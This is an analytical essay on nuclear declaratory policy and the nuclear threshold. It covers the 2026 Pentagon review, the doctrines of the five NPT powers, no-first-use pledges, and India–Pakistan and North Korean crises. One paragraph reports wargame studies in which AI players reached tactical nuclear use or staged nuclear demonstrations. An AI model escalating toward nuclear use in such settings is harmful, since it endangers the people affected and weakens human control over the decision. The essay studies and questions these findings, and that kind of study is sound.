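The American debate reopened in March 2026, when the Pentagon announced a review of nuclear strategy led by Elbridge Colby, its under secretary for policy. Edelman, Creedon and colleagues (2026), who include officials from earlier Republican and Democratic administrations, noted in *Trump's Nuclear Review* that several of their group had recommended such a review.

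In May, Colby told officers at the National War College that the central problem was how to defend interests that were important but "not existential" against nuclear-armed powers (Klippenstein, 2026, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*). On 5 August, at a conference in Omaha, he explained what this meant for nuclear weapons. He said that a massive attack would either cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to what the war was about or never happen, because political leaders would refuse to order it. Liang quotes him as wanting "rationally employable, limited options" that had a chance of managing escalation.

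Colby feared a local conventional war with some nuclear use more than a sudden attack on the United States. He also warned that one side might misread a military move as preparation for a total attack, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American strategic forces, told reporters the same day that a greater variety of launchers would raise the threshold for an enemy considering nuclear use in a region. Breaking Defense also reports that he saw an advantage in creating "ambiguity" about which weapons were present. That ambiguity could make the misreading Colby described more likely.

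It is uncertain how many new weapons the review will recommend. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear deterrence, told Congress that work on regional options would focus on the existing stockpile and launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*. The Senate Armed Services Committee has gone further and recommended new air- and ground-launched tactical weapons in its draft defence bill.

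Joe Cirincione, a nuclear policy analyst, criticized the review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 11 September, in an article reprinted as nuclear-news' *Pentagon's secret plan* (2026). He argued that it could revive the Cold War policy of using battlefield nuclear weapons early in a conventional war, erase the divide between conventional and nuclear force, and reduce a president's fear of "going nuclear". He also objected that a few officials were writing the policy in secret, for a president who can already order a nuclear attack alone. Colby has confirmed that the Pentagon does not plan to publish the results, though by law Congress must receive a summary of changes to the president's nuclear guidance 60 days before they take effect.

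Cirincione's claims about wargames are less well supported. According to nuclear-news' *‘Blurring line between conventional, nuclear forces’* (2026), he wrote that almost every game involving tactical nuclear weapons had escalated rapidly to global war. Several well-known games did, but many others remain secret, so nobody outside government can check the proportion. He added that AI models escalate to global war 95 percent of the time. That figure appears to come from Payne's experiment, in which 95 percent of games reached tactical nuclear use, but very few of those ended in all-out nuclear war. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes another game, in which AI players in a border crisis initially avoided war but staged nuclear demonstrations.

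Some critics of the review welcome another part of it. NBC News reported that Colby wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they can launch. The Arms Control Association says this requirement has inflated arsenals and gives Russia and China a reason to fire early in a crisis. Dropping it would also make it easier for them to believe that an American conventional attack was not the start of a disarming strike. But Congress has already paid to reopen missile tubes on submarines, which would add to the large strategic force that Colby wants to rely on less.

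Whether the review would lower the American threshold for nuclear use depends on whether planners intend to use the small weapons first or only in reply. Colby and Correll gave little indication of which. Liang notes that in 2022 Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and arms factories, which supports Cirincione's suspicion but doesn't prove it. Colby and Correll both said that declaratory policy would stay the same. That policy allows the United States to use nuclear weapons first in extreme circumstances.

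## Do governments' declarations raise or lower the nuclear threshold?

Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when it would or would not use nuclear weapons. A declaration can affect the threshold because enemies and allies who believe it may behave differently, and because the leader who made it may find it harder to act against it. A declaration can also have no effect. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 speech in Detroit did not match the secret instructions he had given his generals.

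The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five nuclear powers, and only one of them, China, promises never to use nuclear weapons first. The other four keep the option of responding to a non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, and differ mainly in how they describe such an attack.

### The declared policies of the five powers

In 2010 the United States reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances". The Trump administration added in the U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its explicitly incomplete list of examples included attacks on American or allied civilians or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or attack warning systems.

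General Paul Selva, vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the Pentagon had added only one sentence to the 2010 policy. A commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative counted two and called the change unprecedented. Selva was partly right, because the 2010 policy already allowed nuclear retaliation for some conventional, chemical and biological attacks. But the new wording was much broader. It covered attacks on "infrastructure", which includes power grids, so a cyberattack could in principle qualify.

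The Biden administration kept the option but described it more narrowly. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* called deterring nuclear attack the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons and said they should also deter a "narrow range" of other attacks with strategic effects, such as a rapid non-nuclear attack by North Korea in East Asia. Colby and Correll said in August 2026 that declaratory policy would stay the same, which presumably leaves this wording in force.

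On 19 November 2024, Russia widened the conditions under which it could use nuclear weapons. Its 2020 doctrine had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*. The new doctrine, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), allows one if the attack poses a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross its border. Russia also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state takes part in or supports it.

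Britain is deliberately vague about when, how and at what scale it would use nuclear weapons. The UK government (2026) says it would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of its NATO allies.

France threatens "unacceptable damage" to anyone who attacks its vital interests, which it does not define precisely. It also reserves the right to fire a single nuclear warning shot before a larger attack. On 2 March 2026 President Macron announced a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence". China Military Online's *How will France's nuclear expansion reshape Europe's security landscape?* (2026) describes the aim as ending Europe's security dependence on the United States. Marcuz (2026), in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO*, argues that France wants to complement rather than replace American protection. If France extends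 its protection to more of Europe, more conflicts could involve its nuclear weapons, even if the conditions for using them stay the same.

| Government | When it would consider using nuclear weapons | Could it reply to a non-nuclear attack? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 | Extreme circumstances, with a broad list of examples | Yes |
| United States, 2022 | Extreme circumstances, with a "narrow range" of non-nuclear cases | Yes |
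| Russia, 2024 | Attack with weapons of mass destruction, or a "critical threat" from conventional ones | Yes |
| Britain, 2026 | Extreme circumstances of self-defence | Yes, by implication |
| France | Threat to vital interests | Yes, by implication |
| China, since 1964 | Only after a nuclear attack | No |

### The case for threatening a nuclear reply

Some non-nuclear attacks could do as much harm as a nuclear one. An engineered disease could kill millions, and a cyberattack that shut down electricity and water for weeks could kill many thousands. If a government promised never to answer such attacks with nuclear weapons, an enemy might think it safer to launch one. The Biden administration rejected a no-first-use pledge for this reason, adding that some allies were particularly vulnerable to non-nuclear attack.

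Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defence secretary in 2018, called that year's addition "stabilizing" and said it would lower nuclear risk, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). He reasoned that enemies who understood the danger would hold back. Vagueness also has an advantage, because a government that lists what it would defend also reveals what it would not. Macron did this in October 2022, when he said that a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine would not directly affect France's fundamental interests. Critics complained that Putin did not need to know this.

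The usual example of a successful threat is President Bush's warning to Iraq about chemical weapons before the Gulf War of 1991, since Iraq did not use them against the American-led coalition. But in his letter to Saddam Hussein, Bush gave the same warning about destroying Kuwait's oil fields and supporting terrorism, and Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells anyway. The threat may have deterred Iraq from using chemical weapons, but Saddam may also have expected them to achieve little against well-equipped troops, or feared that the coalition would march on Baghdad.

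### The case against

Threats of this kind are hard to believe. If hackers cut off a city's electricity and several hundred people died, few governments would expect the president to kill tens of thousands in response. It might also take weeks to find out who was responsible for a cyberattack or an epidemic, and a nuclear attack on the wrong country would be a catastrophe.

In his 2000 article *The Commitment Trap*, Scott Sagan described a further danger of threatening a nuclear reply to a chemical or biological attack. If the enemy attacks anyway, the president who made the threat may feel obliged to carry it out to protect his credibility. The threat can therefore make such an attack less likely and nuclear war more likely, for example if it halves the chance of a biological attack but triples the chance that the president answers one with nuclear weapons.

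The broad clauses also blur the line between conventional and nuclear war. An enemy could easily misjudge what counts as a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack", whereas Schelling's limit of "no nuclear weapons" needs no explanation. Both the American clause of 2018 and the Russian doctrine cover conventional attacks on the systems that support nuclear forces. Acton and Talmadge warned that an air force might bomb such systems for ordinary military reasons.

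New weapons can change how others understand an old declaration. The Arms Control Association argues that building more tactical nuclear weapons without rejecting first use signals that the United States intends to use them against enemy forces and industry. *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) adds that supporters of a bigger arsenal think threats of tactical use are credible only if the United States is superior at every higher level of nuclear war. Colby told the Omaha conference that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other. If he and those supporters are both right, an American threat to use nuclear weapons first against China is not very credible.

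### Pledges of no first use

On the day of its first nuclear test in 1964, China declared that it would "never at any time and under any circumstances" use nuclear weapons first. It proposed a no-first-use treaty to the other four powers in 1994 and submitted a similar initiative in 2024, but the four have shown little interest. But Russia and China agreed in a 2001 treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against each other.

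After American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Chinese strategists debated adding exceptions to China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. They debated exceptions again over Taiwan, but the leadership kept the pledge unchanged. In 2005, Major General Zhu Chenghu suggested that China might attack American cities with nuclear weapons if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, even with only conventional forces. In 2024, the State Department called the pledge ambiguous. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether it would still apply if conventional bombing were destroying China's nuclear missiles.

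For decades, China's no-first-use pledge was more credible because China had few nuclear weapons and stored most warheads away from their missiles, so starting a nuclear war with the United States or the Soviet Union would have been suicidal. A larger arsenal at higher readiness removes some of the evidence that China would keep the pledge, though it does not break it.

The Soviet Union's pledge gives more reason for doubt. It promised no first use in 1982, but the Warsaw Pact's war plans still included heavy nuclear strikes on western Europe. Russia dropped the pledge in 1993, when its conventional forces were weak. A government may make such a promise when it has strong conventional forces and abandon it when it needs nuclear weapons more.

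American leaders have considered a weaker promise, called "sole purpose", that nuclear weapons exist only to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, to answer one. Joe Biden supported this as vice president in January 2017 but did not adopt it as president, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy*. A Pentagon official defended the 2022 policy as "stabilizing", the word Shanahan had used for the broader policy of 2018. The Biden administration kept sole purpose as a long-term goal and said that major changes in the role of nuclear weapons against Russia and China would require verifiable limits on their arsenals.

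### Negative security assurances

A negative security assurance is a promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. These promises support the NPT, because a country that gives up the option of building a bomb wants to know that nobody will use one against it. The United States first made a general promise of this kind in 1978. All five powers gave assurances in 1995, shortly before the NPT's members agreed to make the treaty permanent.

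China promises unconditionally not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that don't have them. In 1995 the other four nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) made an exception for a state that attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear-armed state. The United States dropped this exception in 2010 and now promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear NPT members that comply with their non-proliferation obligations. In 2018 the Trump administration reserved the right to adjust the promise if new non-nuclear weapons became dangerous enough, but the Biden administration left that reservation out.

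Each nuclear power decides for itself whether a country meets the conditions, so the assurance is weakest in a crisis, when a threatened state most needs it. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect its borders and not to use nuclear weapons against it, with the usual exception for an attack made in alliance with a nuclear power. Russia broke the promise about borders in 2014 and again in 2022. It also treats a non-nuclear state's attack as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it, which gives it grounds to claim that the exception applies to Ukraine.

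Some assurances are legally binding. For example, all five powers have ratified a protocol to the 1967 treaty that made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Most assurances are only political statements, and for decades non-nuclear states have asked for a treaty to replace them.

### Geneva, 1985

At their Geneva summit in November 1985, President Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a sentence Reagan had used in a 1982 radio address. They also said that neither side would seek military superiority. The summit was the first between their countries in six years. Relations had been especially bad since 1983, when the United States began deploying new missiles in western Europe and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks.

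The Geneva statement did not rule out first use, and NATO kept that option. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and another in 1991 that cut their strategic forces. The statement probably didn't cause these agreements, since both leaders already wanted to reduce the danger and Gorbachev needed to spend less on weapons. But the statement did let officials in each country quote it against colleagues who planned to win a nuclear war.

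### The five powers, January 2022

On 3 January 2022 the leaders of China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement that repeated the sentence from Geneva. They called avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states one of their foremost responsibilities. They said that nuclear weapons, for as long as they existed, should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". They also said that none of their nuclear weapons were aimed at one another or any other state.

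The governments aimed the statement at non-nuclear members of the NPT, who were frustrated by the lack of disarmament. A conference to review the treaty had been due to start the day after they issued it, but the organisers had just postponed it because of the pandemic. At the time, Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, seven weeks after the statement. Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and three days later he raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. This did not contradict the wording of the January statement, since Ukraine was not a nuclear-weapon state and Russia could say that it was deterring Western intervention. But most governments did not accept that nuclear threats in support of an invasion served "defensive purposes". When the review conference finally met that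 August, Russia blocked its final document because of passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had occupied.

Russia's foreign ministry reaffirmed the statement on 2 November 2022, as concern about nuclear use in Ukraine peaked. Russia would have had little reason to repeat the statement if it considered it worthless, though doing so also required no sacrifice.

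### Bali, 2022, and Lima, 2024

Two weeks later, at a summit in Bali, the leaders of the G20 group of large economies declared, "The use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible." Russia's threats over Ukraine had prompted the sentence. It was stronger than the five powers' statement because it covered threats and made no exception for defence. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, attended in Putin's place, and Russia did not block the declaration.

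Taken literally, the sentence condemns nuclear deterrence, which consists of threatening to use nuclear weapons. None of the G20's six nuclear-armed members changed its policy. They evidently understood the sentence as a warning to Russia. G20 leaders repeated it in New Delhi in 2023, but by then Putin had announced that he would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. Four days before that announcement, he and President Xi had said in a joint statement that nuclear powers should not deploy nuclear weapons abroad.

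Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their armed forces should develop AI prudently. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment on human control in 2022, and American officials had been urging China and Russia to do the same.

This commitment concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons, so it does not directly raise or lower the threshold. A human leader can still order a first strike, and software can still produce a warning that persuades them to. The two presidents arranged no way to check compliance, and Biden left office two months later. Russia has made no equivalent commitment with the United States.

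### Do the words bind?

Most of these declarations are what economists call cheap talk, because governments give up nothing by making them and nobody can enforce them. The Soviet pledge of 1982 and Putin's reversal over Belarus show how little such promises can constrain a government.

Permissive declarations are also a poor guide to what leaders will do. Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones across the Russian border in a single night, which arguably meets one of Russia's published conditions for nuclear use, but Russia responded with conventional weapons. Its doctrine allows the president to order nuclear use under those conditions but does not oblige him to. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* concluded that Russia had lowered its declared threshold to intimidate NATO without making nuclear use in Ukraine more likely. Events so far have supported that judgement.

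Governments argue over declarations a great deal, however, which suggests that declarations matter. A no-first-use pledge would please critics of the United States, but it refuses to make one partly because allies such as Japan might believe the pledge, even if enemies did not. Those allies might then doubt that America would still protect them and build their own nuclear weapons.

Declarations also give others a standard for judging later conduct. After the invasion of Ukraine, governments could point to a sentence that Russia itself had signed rather than argue for a new principle. Such a standard matters only if the leader needs something from the people judging him, as Russia needed trade with China and India in 2022. Pressure from those two governments might have been just as strong without the written statements, so the influence of the statements is hard to separate from it. No leader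 is known to have wanted to use nuclear weapons and held back because of a public pledge.

### Treaties in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits, and in September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did too.

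New START did not restrict first use, so its expiry does not change anyone's declared threshold. But without agreed limits, the United States is further from meeting the Biden administration's condition for reducing the role of nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States can make unilateral promises to limit their arsenals, as Putin did, but these lack the inspections and data exchanges that the treaty provided.

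The NPT's members scheduled their next review conference for April and May 2026. They had failed to agree on a final document at the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. When they last agreed on one, in 2010, they called on the nuclear powers to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their doctrines. By that standard, the American Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 and the Russian doctrine of 2024 were steps backwards.

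### The threat to Iran

More than five weeks into the US and Israeli war with Iran, President Trump set a deadline for a deal that would include reopening the Strait of Hormuz. On the day of the deadline, 7 April 2026, he posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again", according to PolitiFact. He added that he did not want this to happen but that it probably would.

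The White House denied that it had any plans to use nuclear weapons against Iran, according to Al Jazeera's *US denies nuclear plan as deadline on threat to Iran ‘civilisation’ looms*. Joaquin Castro, a Democratic congressman, had called on Trump to clarify his threat against Iran. The Arms Control Association's *A Madman Without a Strategy* (2026) left open whether Trump meant nuclear weapons or massive conventional bombing, and condemned the threat in either case. But Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian called it a "barely veiled threat of a massive nuclear attack on Iran's cities" in an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which nuclear-news reprinted as *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026).

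The wording of Trump's post gives some support to reading it as a nuclear threat, because conventional bombing could not destroy a civilisation of about 90 million people in a night. But Trump had already been threatening Iran's civilian infrastructure. *Trump warns a 'whole civilization will die tonight'* (Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that airstrikes hit two bridges and a train station that day, and that Iranian officials urged young people to form human chains around power plants, which suggests the officials expected an attack on the electricity supply. Later in the same post, Trump welcomed "Regime Change" and the end of 47 years of corruption, so by "civilization" he may partly have meant the Islamic Republic. It seems more likely that he was threatening a conventional attack in exaggerated language, and the United States did not use nuclear weapons.

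American declaratory policy could not settle the question. The United States promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with their obligations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* had pointed out that Iran did not qualify. The Biden administration had written that the United States would not use nuclear weapons to intimidate others, and that it relied on non-nuclear forces to deter Iran. Those statements supported the White House's denial, but they came from a previous administration and were not binding.

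The denial shows that officials did not want the world to think they were threatening a nuclear attack. It is impossible to tell whether that was because they considered such a threat wrong or merely unhelpful. An ambiguous threat can do damage even if the president never meant nuclear weapons, because the targeted country has to consider the worst case. Von Hippel and Mousavian argued that any country facing such a threat would want its own nuclear deterrent.

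## Do India, Pakistan and North Korea observe the restraint?

India, Pakistan and North Korea became openly nuclear-armed long after the protests, test bans and superpower crises that shaped restraint among the older nuclear powers. India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. All three have kept to the tradition of not using nuclear weapons in war, but their policies on first use differ widely. India rules it out with one exception, Pakistan refuses to rule it out, and North Korea has a law that lists the occasions for it.

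### India's pledge

Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee announced a no-first-use policy in May 1998, about two weeks after India's nuclear tests. He also promised never to use nuclear weapons against states that had none. In *23 Years of Nonuse*, a 2021 paper for the Stimson Center, Nina Tannenwald writes that this policy essentially puts the taboo into India's doctrine. Some of India's leaders had moral objections to the bomb, which Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, called a "symbol of evil". They also wanted other countries to accept India as a responsible nuclear power, and the pledge helped India obtain a civil nuclear agreement with the United States in 2008.

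In 2003 India reserved the right to answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons, which would be first use. It also promised "massive" retaliation for a nuclear attack on its forces anywhere, including inside Pakistan.

Ministers have since cast doubt on the pledge. In 2016 the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, asked why India should bind itself, then said he was giving only his personal opinion. A later defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in August 2019 that future policy would depend on circumstances. The government has not formally changed the doctrine. According to Tannenwald, analysts disagree about whether India is acquiring the accurate missiles and surveillance it would need to destroy Pakistan's arsenal first. India's small stockpile is the best evidence that it is not acquiring them.

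Only India's political leaders can authorise the use of its nuclear weapons. For years India also kept its warheads apart from their missiles, which made its no-first-use pledge somewhat more credible because preparing a first strike would have taken time. This separation is weakening now that India has missile submarines, which must carry their warheads at sea to deter an attack.

### Pakistan and the Nasr missile

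Pakistan relies on nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces, as NATO did in the Cold War, so it rejected India's proposal for a joint no-first-use agreement. It has not published a full nuclear doctrine. In January 2002 General Khalid Kidwai, who ran its nuclear planning staff, told visiting Italian scientists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled it economically, or destabilised it from within.

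Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, find this list reassuring because all four conditions are fairly extreme. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he has an interest in presenting its policy as moderate. Vague conditions like "a large part" also leave room for an attack that falls just short of meeting them.

After 2002, the Indian army looked for a way to attack Pakistan without provoking a nuclear response. Its plan, known as Cold Start, was to invade quickly in response to a terrorist attack. According to Watts, Indian troops would seize territory 30 to 50 miles inside Pakistan before the United States could intervene, and India would rely on Pakistan not seeing this as serious enough to use nuclear weapons.

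Pakistan answered with the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres that it first tested in 2011. It can carry a small nuclear warhead for use against invading troops, probably on Pakistan's own soil. Watts thought Pakistani leaders might be assuming, perhaps wrongly, that India would not reply to such a strike with nuclear weapons. India promises massive retaliation to correct that assumption, but the promise has the same weakness as Eisenhower's, because an Indian prime minister might not destroy Pakistani cities over the loss of a tank column. Pakistan's tactical weapons also revived the debate in India over whether no first use was still worthwhile, according to an article in South Asian Voices.

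The Nasr is also harder to control, because its launchers have to be near the front, where the enemy could overrun them or cut their communications. That creates pressure to let officers there decide when to fire. Pakistani officials say the decision always belongs to the National Command Authority, a committee of ministers and commanders chaired by the prime minister. In practice the army dominates nuclear policy. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened its position by creating a strategic commander, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation. No one knows whether central control would survive a fast invasion, since India has never launched one against a nuclear-armed Pakistan.

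### North Korea's law of 2022

North Korea's 2013 law had described its nuclear weapons as a means of repelling and answering an attack by a hostile nuclear power. A new law in September 2022 allowed their use in five situations:

- an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction
- an attack of any kind on the country's leaders or its nuclear command
- a devastating attack on important strategic targets
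- a need to stop a war from expanding or dragging on, or to seize the initiative in it
- any other crisis that threatens the existence of the state or the safety of its people

In the first three situations, the law lets North Korea use nuclear weapons before an attack if it judges that one is imminent. The fourth could cover almost any war that was going badly for North Korea. The law also rules out using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states, unless they join a nuclear power in attacking North Korea. This gives South Korea little reassurance, because it is an American ally with American troops on its soil.

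Kim Jong Un alone commands the weapons, but if an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance. The purpose is probably to deter South Korea and the United States from trying to kill Kim at the start of a war, a step South Korea has openly planned for. North Korea has not explained whether officers or machines would carry out the strike. Either arrangement is dangerous, because a conventional raid on a headquarters, or even a communications failure, could look like the kind of attack described in the law.

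North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in September 2023. That December, Kim Jong Un declared South Korea a hostile state rather than part of the same nation. He also told his forces to prepare to subdue all of South Korea in a war, using nuclear weapons if necessary.

North Korea's conduct has been more cautious than its law. In 2010, already a nuclear power, it sank a South Korean warship and fired about 170 shells and rockets at an island, killing four people there. It has taken no comparable step towards using a nuclear weapon. Watts thought its nuclear threshold might well be high, since using the bomb would almost certainly lead to the regime's prompt destruction. He could imagine an exception if the regime were already collapsing. This restraint comes from fear, and there is little sign that North Korea has any other reason for it. Independent pollsters cannot work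 in the country, so nothing reliable is known about what its people think.

### Kargil and the stand-off of 2001–02

In early 1999 Pakistan secretly sent troops across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, to occupy mountain posts above an important Indian road. India attacked the posts from the ground and the air. Vajpayee forbade his forces to cross the line, although this caused them many more casualties.

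On 31 May Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use any weapon in its arsenal. In early July American intelligence reported that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons for possible use. Pakistani leaders later denied this and said they had no deliverable weapon at the time. Meanwhile, India privately warned Washington that it would widen the war. Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, flew to Washington for help, but President Clinton insisted that he withdraw his troops first. The fighting ended on 26 July.

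The next crisis began when gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001. India blamed Pakistan and mobilised nearly 800,000 troops, and Pakistan mobilised in response. India planned a commando raid across the Line of Control in January but called it off. The danger of war rose again in May 2002, after an attack on a bus and an army camp killed 31 people. Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. Its president, General Pervez Musharraf, said that no sane person could think of nuclear war, while his ambassadors pointed out that Pakistan had not promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Under American pressure, Pakistan acted against some militant groups, and India began withdrawing its troops that October without having invaded.

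Yusuf and Zeb call most of this signalling "noise". They find no public evidence that Pakistan began the preparations it would have needed to use a nuclear weapon, and argue that it mainly wanted to worry Washington into restraining India. But a leader can seriously consider nuclear use before any preparations begin. Musharraf recalled in 2017 that he had considered using nuclear weapons in 2002, had spent sleepless nights over it, and had decided against it because he feared retaliation.

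### Balakot, 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Twelve days later Indian aircraft bombed what India called a terrorist camp near the Pakistani town of Balakot. It was the first time since 1971 that Indian warplanes had crossed the Line of Control to attack. Pakistan launched its own air strike the next day, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot.

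Pakistan's military spokesman made a veiled nuclear threat, and India deployed a submarine that may have carried nuclear missiles. Each side also threatened the other with conventional missiles. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, after the United States, China and others had urged both governments to step back.

Prime Minister Narendra Modi told election rallies that April that he had called Pakistan's nuclear bluff, and that India was not keeping its own nuclear weapons for Diwali, the Hindu festival celebrated with fireworks. Pakistan's spokesman then said that no sane country with such weapons would talk about using them. Both men had obvious audiences in mind, so their remarks are weak evidence of what either government would do. But the spokesman evidently thought Pakistan would gain by sounding like the more responsible power.

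### May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April 2025. The political scientist Christopher Clary reconstructed what followed in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), written within weeks of the fighting. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to terrorism and deliberately avoided Pakistani military targets. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft. India's top general later acknowledged losing aircraft but did not say how many.

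Over the next two nights Pakistan sent waves of drones into India but publicly denied it. India replied with drone attacks on Pakistani air defences, which many Pakistanis saw as fresh aggression. On the night of 9–10 May India hit at least eleven military sites, including several air bases, and Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles at Indian bases. Both sides were using weapons they had never used against each other.

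One of India's targets was the Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners, according to BusinessWorld. Clary told Reuters that the attack may have seemed more dangerous to Pakistan than India intended. He found almost no evidence for a rumour that India had also struck a nuclear storage site, and the Indian air force denied striking one.

The clearest nuclear signal came on the morning of 10 May, when Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was planned. American officials had become alarmed the day before, for reasons they have not disclosed. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, spoke to both governments, and that afternoon their military operations chiefs agreed a ceasefire over an existing hotline. Fewer than 200 people appear to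 have died.

President Trump says he prevented a nuclear war, while India insists it settled the conflict directly with Pakistan. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) concedes that Trump "had a point" because the fighting was so serious. Clary also credits the Americans with a major role but thinks nuclear war was not imminent. He found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises, and thinks both sides chose to stop when either could have found a reason to continue.

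### What Indians and Pakistanis tell pollsters

In internet surveys in 2015, 90 percent of Indians agreed that their country should use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino then gave respondents a scenario in which a terrorist group backed by Pakistan was building a nuclear bomb in a bunker in Lahore. A conventional strike and a nuclear strike would each have a 90 percent chance of success and kill 1,000 Pakistanis. Even so, 53 percent of the Indians preferred the nuclear strike, compared with about a fifth of Americans in the equivalent part of the 2013 experiment.

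The nuclear strike had no stated advantage, so many of these Indians may have wanted to punish Pakistan or doubted that the conventional strike would work as well. People who answer internet surveys in India are also likely to be richer and more urban than the population as a whole. The result is still hard to reconcile with a strong taboo.

Gallup Pakistan polled Pakistanis in March 2019, just after the Balakot crisis. Sixty percent opposed using nuclear weapons first in a conflict with India and 28 percent were in favour. Forty-four percent thought Pakistan would use nuclear weapons in a war that required them, and 41 percent thought it would not. Tannenwald considers the opposition to first use remarkable in a country where nuclear nationalism is strong. But the question was general, and the Indian surveys show how much such answers can shift once people have a particular enemy and target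 in mind. The polls therefore do not show that Pakistanis are more averse to first use than Indians.

### Fear or norm?

India was winning the Kargil War and did not need nuclear weapons, although its restraint is often cited as evidence of a nuclear taboo. Its restraint lay in not widening the conventional war. Accounts from inside the government suggest that Vajpayee feared a Pakistani nuclear strike if Indian forces crossed the Line of Control, and India had been more willing to invade in 1965 and 1971, before either country had nuclear weapons. Indian officials also said they wanted to keep the world's sympathy. Tannenwald concludes that both deterrence and concern for reputation restrained India, and that Indian leaders may not have fully accepted the taboo themselves.

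What India's generals told each other in private is better evidence of a norm, because they had no foreign audience to impress. During the war the army chief wrote confidentially to his commanders that nuclear weapons "are political weapons and will not be used in war-fighting".

Pakistan's restraint at Kargil is limited evidence of a taboo. Although it was losing, it was losing captured mountain posts, not its own territory, and it may have had no usable weapon. Musharraf's account of 2002 points to fear of retaliation. President Asif Ali Zardari did object on moral grounds, saying in 2008 that Pakistan would never use nuclear weapons first and that he had always opposed the idea of them. The army made clear that he had no authority to change the policy.

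The taboo discourages Pakistan from using nuclear weapons, but it also gives Pakistan a reason to threaten their use, because others want to preserve the taboo. Tannenwald points out that a war between India and Pakistan would not directly threaten the United States, yet American diplomats rush to intervene when there are hints of nuclear use, partly because they want the record of non-use to continue. In 2002 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, told Musharraf that nuclear use was unthinkable and that he should "stop scaring everyone".

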